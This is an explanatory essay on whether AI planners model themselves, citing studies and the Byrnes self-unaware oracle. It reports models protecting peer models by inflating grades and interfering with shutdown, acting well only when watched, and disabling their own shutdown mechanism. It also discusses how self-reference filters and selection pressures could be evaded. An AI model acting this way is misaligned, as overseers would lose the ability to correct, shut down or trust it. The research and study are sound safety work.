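A model that protects other systems as readily as itself may not have a special preference for its own continuation. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models in scenarios where one AI had to grade another's work or manage the files that made up the other AI. Doing the task properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompts never asked the models to prevent this, and only described how the two had worked together.

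All eight models sometimes protected their partner model, for example by raising its grade or interfering with its shutdown. Some behaved well only when they thought somebody was watching. Rates of protection reached 99% with cooperative partners, but the models also protected partners they recognised as uncooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly and refused to do the task, whereas other models tended to act in secret.

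The other model's survival did nothing for the assigned task, unlike the rival planner's survival in the crop-pest example, and protecting that model meant doing the task badly. Kahn reports that the prompts also didn't stress the importance of the goal, so the usual explanation for the blackmail results doesn't apply. The researchers list other possible explanations, including role-play, imitation of training text, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve other models.

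*Peer Preservation in LLMs* replicated the original study with five of the models, using 50 runs per condition, and found the same general pattern. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2, so the benefit of reasoning in the upgrade test may not extend to other settings.

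The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across the four models tested, protection of the employee and the AI didn't differ significantly. This is evidence against a special loyalty to AI systems. A general reluctance to harm a colleague is a simpler explanation, but that reluctance could still make a model a poor judge of whether to keep a rival planner or a human adviser.

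The same reluctance may explain some apparent self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs when another model was present, but in only 1% when it was alone. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its own shutdown would cause its partner to lose a companion. If that reasoning affected what Gemini 3 Flash did, the model was protecting itself partly for its partner's sake.

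## How much do current AI planners know about themselves?

In most of those tests, researchers used the prompt to tell the model what it was and what threatened it. The information a planner has about itself without such help depends largely on how designers build its world model. One family of planners searches over a simulator that contains only what the task needs. In the other, a language model proposes plans and predicts their results, so any text about AI in its training data can affect a prediction.

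### Searching inside a simulator

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plays chess, Go and Atari games by searching over a model it learned. Rodionov (2026) notes in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that this model doesn't reconstruct the full board or screen. It learns only the predictions planning needs: the reward, the value of a position, and the policy (the moves the search will probably choose). The value and policy are predictions about MuZero's own play and search, and MuZero uses them at every move, although its model contains no facts about computers or AI.

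Current learned world models work similarly. As *World Models* (2026) explains, the planner keeps a latent state, a compressed numerical summary of its situation. For each candidate sequence of actions, the learned model predicts the latent states that would follow, and other learned predictors score them. If such a system controls a walking robot, the state will include facts about the robot's body, such as its joint angles, and the model may predict that a jump would break a leg. But as with AIXI, the actions come from outside the model. Even if the jump would also smash the computer running the search, the model would still accept a command for the next second and predict how the remaining leg would move.

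Some of the newest planners write their own simulators. Rodionov had OpenAI models play the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must discover each game's rules and goal while using as few moves as possible. In the strictest of four set-ups, the language model wrote a simulator and a planner in Python, with instructions to check that the simulator reproduced the recorded screens exactly. The simulator takes a state and an action, and returns the new state and whether the level is still running, complete or lost. The state contains the level number and whatever objects the language model thinks the game contains, and the action is the name of a move, sometimes with a position on the screen.

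Rodionov's instructions limit this simulator to a single attempt at a level. The language model has more information, because its prompt states that it will get another attempt after losing. A move that loses the level but reveals a rule could help on the next attempt. The simulator treats that move only as a loss, so the language model has to recognise its value without help from the search.

The omission did little harm in these games. With the strictest set-up, gpt-5.6-sol completed every public level and scored about 99% for efficiency relative to people, though it was released after the games, which may have been in its training data. But an agent may know more than it includes in the simulator it writes. In early tests, Rodionov found one clear case of an agent getting information it wasn't meant to have, and an apparent case of an agent starting a second copy of the game to use as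 a free simulator.

### A language model as its own simulator

In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write plans. Each plan starts with the model's estimate of the current state, then alternates between actions and predicted states. Before each step, the model decides whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or act at once. Further training by trial and error made the plans 22.8% longer on average but hardly changed how often the model planned.

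These states are ordinary text, so they aren't limited to a set list of variables. A plan for a web search could include "the search tool has stopped working" or "I have two searches left", but the format doesn't require it.

In *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a small language model had to write, before acting, what would probably happen next and the probability that its plan would succeed. That probability is partly a prediction about the model itself, because the model has to carry out the plan. Part of the training reward is I − (q − I)², where q is the stated probability and I is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without the first I, the model could do well by predicting failure and making sure it failed. With it, a perfect forecast of failure earns 0 and a perfect forecast of success earns 1. The reward therefore favours forecasts that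 help to bring about success, which consequence-invariant training would forbid.

Models can also learn to write plausible forecasts that predict little. This happened when Zhang and colleagues used only the later stages of training, on examples of the format and then by trial and error. To improve the forecasts, they had to add an earlier stage that used many recorded tasks, with summaries of what happened next.

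Using one language model as both planner and world model goes back at least to RAP, a 2023 system that *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes as planning with an internal world model. Other designs separate the roles. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), the planner proposes calls to software tools, a world model simulates the replies, and the planner revises its plan. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers language models that simulate web pages and other text environments. Such a simulator predicts what a web page will do, so the planner is again outside the world model, even though both may be language models.

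### Where the self-model comes from

If the ministry rebuilt the crop-pest service around a language model that runs its own simulations, all five parts of a self-model would be easy to supply. Training text about AI describes how people react to AI advice, how language models choose their words, and what kinds of computers the models run on. This covers the planner's output, procedure and hardware in general terms, but the text mostly describes older systems because people wrote it before this model existed.

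A system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, can add the service's name, its tools and the terms of its contract. Because the prompt addresses the model as "you", the model can also learn that these facts are about itself (indexical self-knowledge). A memory file with notes from last year's plan gives the model information about earlier runs and suggests that there will be later ones. With tools, the model can look up much of the rest, for example by opening the file that sets the length limit for its answers or checking whether the data centre has a generator.

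A model with all these facts might still predict its own behaviour badly, and it might use neither the facts nor the predictions when it chooses a plan. Researchers have tested each possibility separately.

### What models know about their identity and circumstances

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from real use or from tests in 13 benchmarks. For a random pair with one transcript of each kind, the judges rate the test transcript as more test-like over 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is mainly knowledge about AI testing in general, since a judge can use it on another model's transcript. Models also apply such knowledge to themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being in a test significantly more than the company's earlier models had.

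Their knowledge of their own identity is less exact. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models under false identities. The models corrected the false identity and named the right model family in 314 trials, and gave a confused answer or refused in six. None gave its exact model name, and the older models without reasoning were much less sure what they were. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to make models misidentify themselves. Those that claimed another developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may be partly because training text contains so much about those companies' models.

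An earlier test, the Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024, included instructions that a model can follow only if it knows what it is. In an example from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the prompt asks for German if the reader is an AI and another language if not, and some models correctly answered in German. This requires indexical self-knowledge, but only enough to know "I am an AI". *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) points out that the dataset never required a model to simulate its own execution.

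### Does a model predict itself better than others do?

A model can describe itself quite well using only general knowledge of how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed their study, *Strangers to Themselves*, to separate this general knowledge from knowledge specific to the model. They measured 12 models on nine evaluations, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure and breaking rules. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. The researchers then asked the models to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear match, and 0 means the predictions don't help tell high rates from low ones.

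| Information given | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model's, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model's, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's results in other situations | The model's, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's results in other situations | An outside model's | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model's, about itself | 0.24 |
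| The exact test questions | The model's, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The average of other models', about themselves | 0.35 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself never did better than the alternatives. Averaging other models' actual behavior, which required no questions, gave a correlation of 0.53.

The models differed enough for self-knowledge to be useful. In tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, Blandfort and Pawar estimated that up to about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Predictions in these tests were also weak, although the models saw only the start of each long task, which makes any forecast difficult. The three most advanced models in the study showed no clear advantage in predicting themselves.

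Asking models about themselves had one consistent effect, which was to lower their predictions of harmful behaviour. Given only a description, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. So if the ministry asks the crop-pest service whether it would favour its own renewal, a "no" is weak evidence. The ministry would learn more by running the upgrade test from both sides.

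Training can improve self-prediction, but it can also change the behaviour being predicted, which creates a fixed-point problem. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training changed that behaviour, so the models partly described what they had been like before. Repeated rounds of measuring and training might bring the descriptions and the behaviour into line, as yearly retraining did for the pest forecasts. In this study, what a model learned about one kind of behaviour didn't carry over broadly to others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a more practical success, in which models learned to predict how edits to a prompt would change their answers. The paper doesn't claim that the models did this by examining themselves.

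### Predicting the next answer

Models do better when the question is about a single answer. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict a specific word from the first ten of their reply, without writing the reply first. In other tasks, models had to predict their choices in ethical dilemmas, identify which version of a question had produced one of their answers, and write clues to help a fresh copy of the same model guess a secret word. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

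This is consistent with Blandfort and Pawar. A model asked for the fourth word of its reply can start working out the reply, but it can't use that method to work out how often it would give in to users across hundreds of conversations. In an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than an outside model trained on the same behaviour. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the first model could have been simulating itself, which requires no separate ability to inspect its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another objection, that a model predicts similar models better and is most similar to itself.

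Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning first, what it would choose in the dilemmas after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to those later choices than its immediate answers were. This result is the closest to what Plan B requires. A planner that could do the same with pest surveys could estimate how a second run would revise the plan. But the dilemmas had only two options and the model already had all the facts, whereas the second run will depend on a survey that nobody has carried out yet.

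### Can models observe their own workings?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence mixed on whether models have access to their inner states that outsiders lack. For example, after writing a sentence, a model can sometimes correctly report its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) set out to compare such reports with estimates by other models that had seen the same prompt and sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the actual setting, so it seems to judge from the style, as any reader could.

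In another kind of experiment, researchers alter a model's internal activity directly and ask whether it notices. Anthropic's models sometimes noticed. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported internal tampering in this condition too, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish tampering from the effects of the prompt. They may have noticed something unusual without knowing where it came from.

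A planner doesn't need this ability to rank plans, just as the crop-pest search doesn't need to observe its own processor. But if a model lacks the ability, its explanation of why it chose a plan may be only a plausible guess.

### Using self-knowledge to finish a task

Researchers test separately whether a model acts on facts about itself, by giving it a task it can't finish in its present state. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues ran models as agents on a simulated computer where the models could edit their own settings. In one challenge, a setting cuts off the agent's answers before they are long enough for the task. Nobody tells the agent this, and it has to find the file that contains the setting and raise the limit. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, passed three of 11 such challenges, where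 passing meant succeeding in more than 20% of attempts. Much stronger models have come out since.

Three of those challenges drew on an earlier set of tests, *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024). *MISR* gave agents ordinary work, such as a series of arithmetic problems, that they could complete only by first changing something about themselves or their tools. An agent might have to raise its message limit, shorten its response time or repair a faulty calculator. Harder versions gave fewer hints, and in the hardest self-modification tasks a careless edit would shut the agent down. No model passed the hardest versions, even counting the best of ten attempts.

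The models could nearly always do the underlying work. The best models succeeded about half the time when the researchers told them exactly which setting to change, so part of the difficulty was realising that they needed to change anything. A system prompt that encouraged agents to think about their limitations improved results by 5% to 20%, depending on the task.

These tests require a practical form of indexical self-knowledge. Like Perry in the supermarket, the agent has to realise that the limit in the file is the one cutting off its own messages. It changes the setting only to finish the arithmetic, and none of these tests requires it to compare plans by their effects on its later runs.

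### Estimating its own chances

Models also use predictions about themselves to decide whether to attempt a task, and those predictions tend to be too optimistic. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents judged their chances of success less accurately after seeing a proposed solution than before starting.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how models' estimates of their own success relate to their choices. The researchers offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, so its expected profit in dollars was 2p − 1, where p was its probability of success. They chose the contracts so that the model could fulfil about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on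 average, while one that accepted only those it could fulfil would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

Every model overestimated its chances of success, but its decisions were roughly rational given its estimates. Experience helped some models. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost no profit. Sonnet mainly became more cautious, and was no better at predicting which contracts it could fulfil.

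This is good evidence that models' choices fit their predictions of their own success. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model could base its predictions on how hard a task would be for any AI. In longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

If a planner were equally overconfident about its later runs, it would have a mistaken reason to protect them. Suppose the crop-pest service expects Plan B to succeed with probability 0.80 if there is a second run, but the true probability is 0.70. Plan C, with its contract and generator, would then have a true probability of 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.62 − 0.01 = 0.686, so the ministry would do better with Plan A, at 0.70. The service would still calculate 0.781 for Plan C and recommend the generator. The ministry could check the 0.80 against the record of past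 second runs, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest it should ask a different model to read that record.

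## Can the self-model be left out of a capable planner?

A ministry that didn't want its planning service to recommend Plan C, with its prepaid contract and generator, might ask for a service without a self-model. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed something close to this in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). He called the post preliminary brainstorming and corrected parts of it after readers objected.

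### What the oracle models and how people query it

Byrnes's oracle builds a world model by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as the next words on a web page. The oracle itself has no special status in this model. If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn about that supercomputer and its AI project from news stories, but nothing in the model marks the project as "me". Byrnes's design therefore leaves out indexical self-knowledge, though the model could still contain the other four parts of a self-model.

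People query the oracle by asking for a conditional prediction. To find a cure for cancer, they have a program search the world model for the most probable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. The program writes the scenario to disk and stops. If the scenario describes a scientist who combines two therapies, people can then combine them themselves.

Byrnes argued that a system with no knowledge that it is a calculation running in the physical world could not set out to manipulate people or preserve itself. He saw the main danger as an answer that might leave out something important, such as a plague that a proposed cure would start. Users could reduce this risk by asking follow-up questions about side effects and by rejecting very unlikely scenarios.

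The form of the query matters for safety at least as much as the missing "me". Suppose the ministry asks the oracle for the most probable scenario in which the pest disappears. The world model gives a 60% chance that the ministry will spray and a 60% chance that spraying would work, so this scenario has a probability of 36%. It gives a 2% chance that the ministry will carry out Plan C and a 78.1% chance that Plan C would work, so that scenario has a probability of about 1.6%. The oracle therefore describes spraying. A planner with the same world model, also without a "me", would pick Plan C if it scored each option by its chance of success once tried.

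A commenter on the post made the general point that a system that chooses its text by the predicted consequences is an agent, whether or not its memory includes which computer it runs on. Byrnes's query avoids that kind of choice, but it mostly returns what people were likely to do anyway. This is less of a drawback when the query is about cancer, where the useful part of the answer is a fact nobody knows yet, than when a ministry is choosing among known methods.

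### When the oracle reads about itself

Byrnes himself raised the hardest case. Suppose people publish the oracle's cure for cancer, and the oracle still has read-only access to the internet, where newspapers are full of stories about the famous oracle in Mexico. When somebody asks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the most likely scenario may be that the scientists in Mexico use their oracle and learn of a treatment. To fill in the treatment, the oracle has to predict what the famous oracle would say.

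An oracle can't simulate itself in full, but it can use a rough third-person model of itself based on news stories and perhaps its own published source code. Byrnes thought this would be dangerous only if the oracle expected the famous oracle in those stories to manipulate its readers, since the scenario would then include the manipulation. He considered that expectation a bizarrely specific error for a world model to make.

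The error seems less strange for a system trained on the web, which contains a lot of writing about deceptive AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that such writing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy if a system learns that powerful AI tends to be misaligned and then acts accordingly. The oracle could do this without identifying with the AI it had read about, just by continuing the story in the most likely way.

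As a precaution, Byrnes suggested asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle. This removes the loop from that query, but it also excludes any treatment that people would find only with an oracle's help. Such treatments will make up a larger share of the total as more scientists use AI.

### Could training produce such a world model?

One objection is that a system that affects the world will often predict it better if it knows that it does. The consequence-blind oracle was wrong about the farmers because it ignored its own influence. However, training favors this self-knowledge only if the training data contain reactions to the system's answers. If an oracle is trained once on old data, self-knowledge won't improve its predictions during training.

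One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe in this respect but raised a more serious objection, that nobody knew how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a system would be one. Byrnes's own examples illustrate the difficulty. He had first written that any deterministic computation without further input is self-unaware, because its result is the same wherever it runs. He withdrew the claim after the commenter pointed out that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can be a deterministic program too.

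He had also cited a computer of unlimited power that searches all possible programs for the one that best predicts the internet. He later noted that the search itself may have no self-model while the program it finds does. He also gave the example of an algorithm modelled on the human neocortex, but people have a neocortex and are self-aware.

Byrnes replied with an example that he admitted was unrealistic. In it, designers list a vast number of possible world models, none of which has anything labelled "me" or "my actions". A simple controller tests each model against the data, raises the probability of those that predict well, and keeps the best. The result is self-unaware because every candidate lacked the label. Developers don't choose a neural network's concepts this way. Training finds whatever internal structure predicts well, and researchers then have to work out what it represents.

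### Two links that designers could cut

In the discussion, Byrnes said a system needs two kinds of knowledge to learn how its own computation affects the world. It needs to know about the computation, such as "I wrote 0 into register X", and about what follows, such as "the programmers read register X and then changed their behaviour".

To prevent the system from knowing about its own computation, designers would have to keep all information about the running program out of the world model. Byrnes hoped to do this with formal verification. Programmers would label some variables as part of the world model and others as information about the system, and a checker would prove that the two never mix. Hardware could still leak information. For example, if a timing error made a result depend on which of two processes finished first, the result would reveal something about the physical machine.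 A commenter doubted that any such boundary can hold because, as Demski and Garrabrant argued, the line between a system and its world exists only in our models.

The self-model is especially hard to leave out of a language model, because the model reads its own earlier words in an answer each time it writes the next one. It may treat those words as text by an unknown author, but it has the information to recognise them as its own if training makes that useful.

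To cut the knowledge of consequences instead, designers would need data that the system's outputs had never influenced. The commenter who suggested this was pessimistic about it because of a previous job at an advertising company. The company had removed enough personal details from its customer data to meet the legal standard, but staff later found they could still narrow down each customer's identity to within three people on average. The crop-pest service would also have the problem that, after a year, the survey results it needs for revising the plan are effects of the plan.

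Scientist AI keeps both kinds of knowledge but removes the reward for using them, so the data doesn't need to be scrubbed. Its designers say this approach doesn't cover a search built on top of the system.

### A simulator for one domain

The self-model is much easier to leave out of a planner that never had a general world model, such as a chess program. Byrnes described such a program's search as taking place in "Algorithm Land", among variables and functions, rather than in the real world of transistors and power supplies. Physically, a brilliant chess move is just another pattern of switching transistors. Using the computer's memory to send radio signals would matter a great deal in the real world, but it is a meaningless series of operations in Algorithm Land.

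The developers of the crop-pest service could build a simulator that covers insects, fields, weather and farmers but not planning services or data centres. A similar omission did little harm in Rodionov's games, but eradicating a pest is less self-contained than those games. The simulator couldn't represent Plan B's second run, and it wouldn't show the harm in flooding a valley that contained a hospital its designers had forgotten to include.

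Somebody also has to decide what the simulator should contain. If a language model writes it, as in Rodionov's experiments, the ministry would have to inspect the simulator for entries such as "service available in month twelve". The ministry could manage this if the simulator were a few thousand lines of code, but not if it were a neural network.

### Training without text about AI

For language models, the most obvious step is to remove text about AI from the training data. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes this as an easy way to prevent self-awareness. To deceive its overseers, a model would need to know that it is an AI in training, how training works, how tests differ from real use, and what the overseers are looking for. All this would be hard to work out from unrelated text. The post estimates that removing two discussion forums and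 the machine-learning papers from one large archive would eliminate about 80% of the relevant material.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how such filtering affects behaviour. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, a blocklist removed documents that discussed AI or described other intelligent non-human beings negatively. It flagged 9.3% of the main training data and 7.9% of the data for a later stage, and the researchers repeated other documents to replace what was removed.

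Each model then answered questions about an AI in a difficult situation, choosing between one aligned and one misaligned answer. The misaligned answer would help with many possible goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The unfiltered model chose it 45% of the time on one set of questions and 40% on another, while the filtered model chose it 31% and 22% of the time. Filtering barely reduced ability. After further training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven standard tests, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model.

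Adding text worked better than removing it. When about 1% of the training data consisted of invented documents in which AIs behaved well under pressure, the rates of misaligned answers fell to 9% and 6%, even though the ordinary text about AI was left in. The best model in the study was therefore trained on more text about AI than the unfiltered model was.

These results don't show how the models would plan. The unfiltered model's result was not far from the 50% that random choice would give, and Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. The filter left basic knowledge of AI in place, and the prompt identified the model as an AI assistant. In the terms of *self awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal*, the filter reduced self-knowledge (what a model knows about the system that bears its name) but not self-location, which corresponds to indexical self-knowledge.

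A more thorough method is to train only on text from before computers existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. It can learn a little programming from examples in its prompt. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the function that decodes the message. But all its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. On general tests it did worse than a model with the same design and amount of computation but modern training data. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 only halved the gap in knowledge.

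Much of that gap is unrelated to AI. Error-prone scanning software converts old books to text, and in one experiment training on such text was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Comparing old and modern models therefore overstates how much a model loses when only AI is left out of its training text, and the filtering results are a better guide to that loss.

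The old-text models are more useful as evidence of how text gets past a filter. The 1930 model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two leaks in their model to library records. The records sometimes gave later volumes of a journal or other series the date of the first volume, so a later volume could pass as a text from before 1913. The model had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from one such volume. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a collection of Chinese texts from before 1424 in which a developer later found eighteenth-century editing in 19% of the documents.

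Luo and colleagues measured these leaks with questions about historical events. One version of their model correctly answered 0.1% of the questions about events after 1913, or 0.6% by a looser standard. These low rates are only partly reassuring, because the model also answered just 6.2% of the questions about earlier events, or 20.3% by the looser standard. A better model would probably have retained more of whatever had leaked.

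Later training can also bring back what the filter removed. Levine and colleagues used a modern AI model to judge their model's answers, and after this training a smaller version wrote in the list format typical of today's chatbots. It had learned this habit from the judgements, without reading about AI assistants.

Missing facts may also be easy to infer. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that models can combine individually harmless-looking clues to infer a much broader character or worldview. A filter that judges each document separately would let all the clues through. Users can also state the facts themselves. For example, a ministry that wants advice about renewing its planning contract will have to tell the service about the contract. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that filtered out dangerous technical knowledge, lacked that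 knowledge but could still use it when it appeared in their prompt.

Developers could also hide names at the time of use. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaces the names of people, places and events with placeholders, both in training and in each query, and restores them in the answer. A service built this way would receive a placeholder instead of its own name. But the query would still describe a planner that depends on a data centre, which is enough for a search to find Plan C. Removing knowledge after training is even weaker. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), current methods fail if somebody who wants the knowledge back trains the model for a few more steps.

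Filtering hinders AI safety work, because researchers want models to help with alignment research. Google DeepMind suggests training a separate model for that work under stricter safety measures. The 2023 proposal would first screen the filtered model, then teach it about alignment if it seems safe. In both cases, developers have to trust the model that knows most about AI with research on controlling AI.

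### Filtering an agent's thoughts as it works

Designers could filter the text that a language-model agent writes while it plans, instead of changing its training data. After each thought, a program asks the same model whether the text refers to the system producing it. If the answer is yes, the program discards the thought and asks for another. Using one model for both jobs makes it harder for a reference to get past the check, because a hint too subtle for the model to notice when checking should also be too subtle for it to notice when it reads its own notes later.

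A thought such as "prevent power cuts in the valley" would pass the program's check, even though preventing them protects the data centre. To catch such cases, the program would also have to check a reason for every action, which the agent would write down before the action enters its long-term memory. The generator in Plan C would then fail the check, because its purpose is to keep the service running for the second run.

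Plan B would fail as well, because it sends the ministry back to the same service after a year. If the agent wrote "consult a planning service" instead, the plan would pass, and so might one that included a generator for "the planning service's data centre". The filter can't easily distinguish the agent from an ordinary supplier without using the knowledge it is meant to remove. Two agents could also protect each other without triggering the filter, since neither would refer to itself. A hostile user could stop the agent by filling its notes with true statements about it.

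Such a filter needs at least one extra model call for each thought. It would interfere less with work that seldom involves the agent, such as writing code to a specification. The filter has no results yet, and the important question is how often self-protecting steps get through, which nobody can work out from the design alone.

*No-self as an alignment target* suggests changing the self-model instead of removing it. Developers would train language models to see themselves as ending after each answer and to be content with that. They could test a model by giving it prompts that strongly encourage a sense of self and measuring how much it writes before it stops. A commenter replied that someone who doesn't mind dying may still resist death because they have aims to achieve. Plan C is a similar case because the search chose it for its effect on the pest.

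### Which planning tasks need which part?

Designers rarely need to leave out the whole self-model, because different tasks use different parts of it, and people or ordinary code can often supply the missing parts.

| Part of the self-model | A task that uses it | A possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Predicting how farmers will react to a published plan | Officials choose how to announce it |
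| Procedure | Deciding how long to search, or predicting similar planners | A fixed stopping rule, or a call to the other planner's users |
| Hardware and access | Avoiding plans that cut off the planner's own power | A list of sites that no plan may damage |
| Later runs | Planning for repeated consultation | A fixed assumption about future advice |
| Indexical self-knowledge | Repairing or adjusting the system while it acts | A technician |

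To budget its computation, a planner has to estimate how much more searching would improve its plan. Suppose another day of searching would usually raise the plan's chance of success by 0.01, but delaying spraying by a day would lower it by 0.02. The service should then stop searching. It can learn how much a day of searching usually helps from its record of scores, as a chess program might learn when further thought is unlikely to change its move. This is knowledge about the planner's own search procedure, but it can stay in a small stopping rule outside the world model, where no plan can act on it.

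Planning for repeated consultation is harder to separate from an incentive to protect the planner. Without an entry for later runs, the search reverts to Plan A. If the designers fix the chance of later advice at 0.6, the search can choose Plan B, which recovers about a third of Plan C's advantage over Plan A. Because the chance is fixed, no plan gets credit for protecting the service. The officials could still decide to buy a generator themselves.

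Predicting similar systems takes less self-knowledge than it seems to. Suppose two neighbouring ministries use copies of the service, and the only station that breeds sterile insects can fully supply only one of them. The insects succeed with probability 0.80 with a full supply and 0.60 with half a supply, while spraying succeeds with probability 0.70. If each copy ignores the other, both recommend the insects, and each ministry gets half a supply and a 0.60 probability of success.

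If the world model predicts that the neighbour's service will recommend insects, the search switches to spraying. General knowledge of such services is enough for this prediction, even if the model doesn't include the fact that the other service is a copy of the planner. But the copy makes the same calculation and also switches, so the prediction is wrong and neither ministry uses the insects. Both get 0.70. Here a phone call between officials would help more than a better self-model, because it would let one ministry have the insects, at 0.80, while the other sprays.

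A planner also doesn't need a self-model to avoid accidental self-damage, such as the ignorant planner's flood. The ministry could forbid any plan that floods the valley and keep its reasons out of the world model. This works only for hazards somebody has thought of. A planner with a full self-model could find the others, but it would also find the benefits of Plan C.

A planner that only prints its plans can do without indexical self-knowledge more easily than any other part of the self-model, but a system that acts needs that part most. Byrnes conceded in a footnote that his approach didn't extend to agents, because a self-unaware system that began to act would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour. He added that his oracle was incompatible with reinforcement learning, as far as he could tell, and needed a person in the loop. He hoped that people could still use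 the oracle to improve AI systems, including the oracle itself, by describing those systems to it in the third person.

A commenter doubted that everyone would settle for the restricted version. Once someone had a powerful model of the whole world, the commenter expected somebody else to build an agent with it soon, because agents are so useful. Byrnes agreed that the incentive to build agents would never disappear, but thought that an oracle able to invent technology might help people prepare for what came next.

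### Selection without a self-model

Leaving out the self-model stops a search from reasoning its way to self-protection, but self-protection can also arise without reasoning. For most of evolutionary history, organisms preserved themselves and reproduced without representing why. A commenter raised this against Byrnes, who answered by distinguishing three cases. A system may protect itself no more often than chance, like a rock. It may do so by chance at first and then more often once the behaviour has proved beneficial, like a population of bacteria. Or it may do so from the start because it foresees the benefit, like a person.

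Byrnes placed his oracle in the first group. He argued that to repeat a useful action, a system has to store the fact that the action had a good result, as bacteria do in their DNA, and a self-unaware system has nowhere to store it. Another commenter replied that the record can lie outside the system. If many prediction projects differ by chance in ways that affect whether people shut them down, the surviving projects will increasingly be those with biases that help them avoid shutdown. Byrnes compared this to camera makers copying the features that engineers like, which worries nobody. But cameras don't learn, and selection can act on far more behaviour in a system that does.

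A commenter also recalled a program that learned to win a contest by claiming so much memory that its competitors on the same computer ran out. It had no information about the other programs and learned the habit through trial and error. Byrnes didn't dispute that such accidents happen, but he argued that long chains of real-world steps, such as seizing a power grid to avoid shutdown, are astronomically unlikely to arise by chance. That seems right when only the final step is rewarded, but it is less reassuring when each small step brings its own reward, as claiming memory did.

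In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed experimentally that selection can bring out such behaviour in learners with no world model. They studied learners that can improve their results by changing their own future inputs, although the designers want them to improve only by doing the task better. This incentive may not affect an ordinary learner, which never connects its present outputs to its later results. The researchers asked whether a different training method would make learners follow the incentive.

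In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each if the learner ignores how its predictions affect the numbers. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for each gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for one number raises its error from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the other's error entirely, so the total falls to about 1.25. The learner consists only of its two predictions, with no inputs and nothing that could represent the learner itself.

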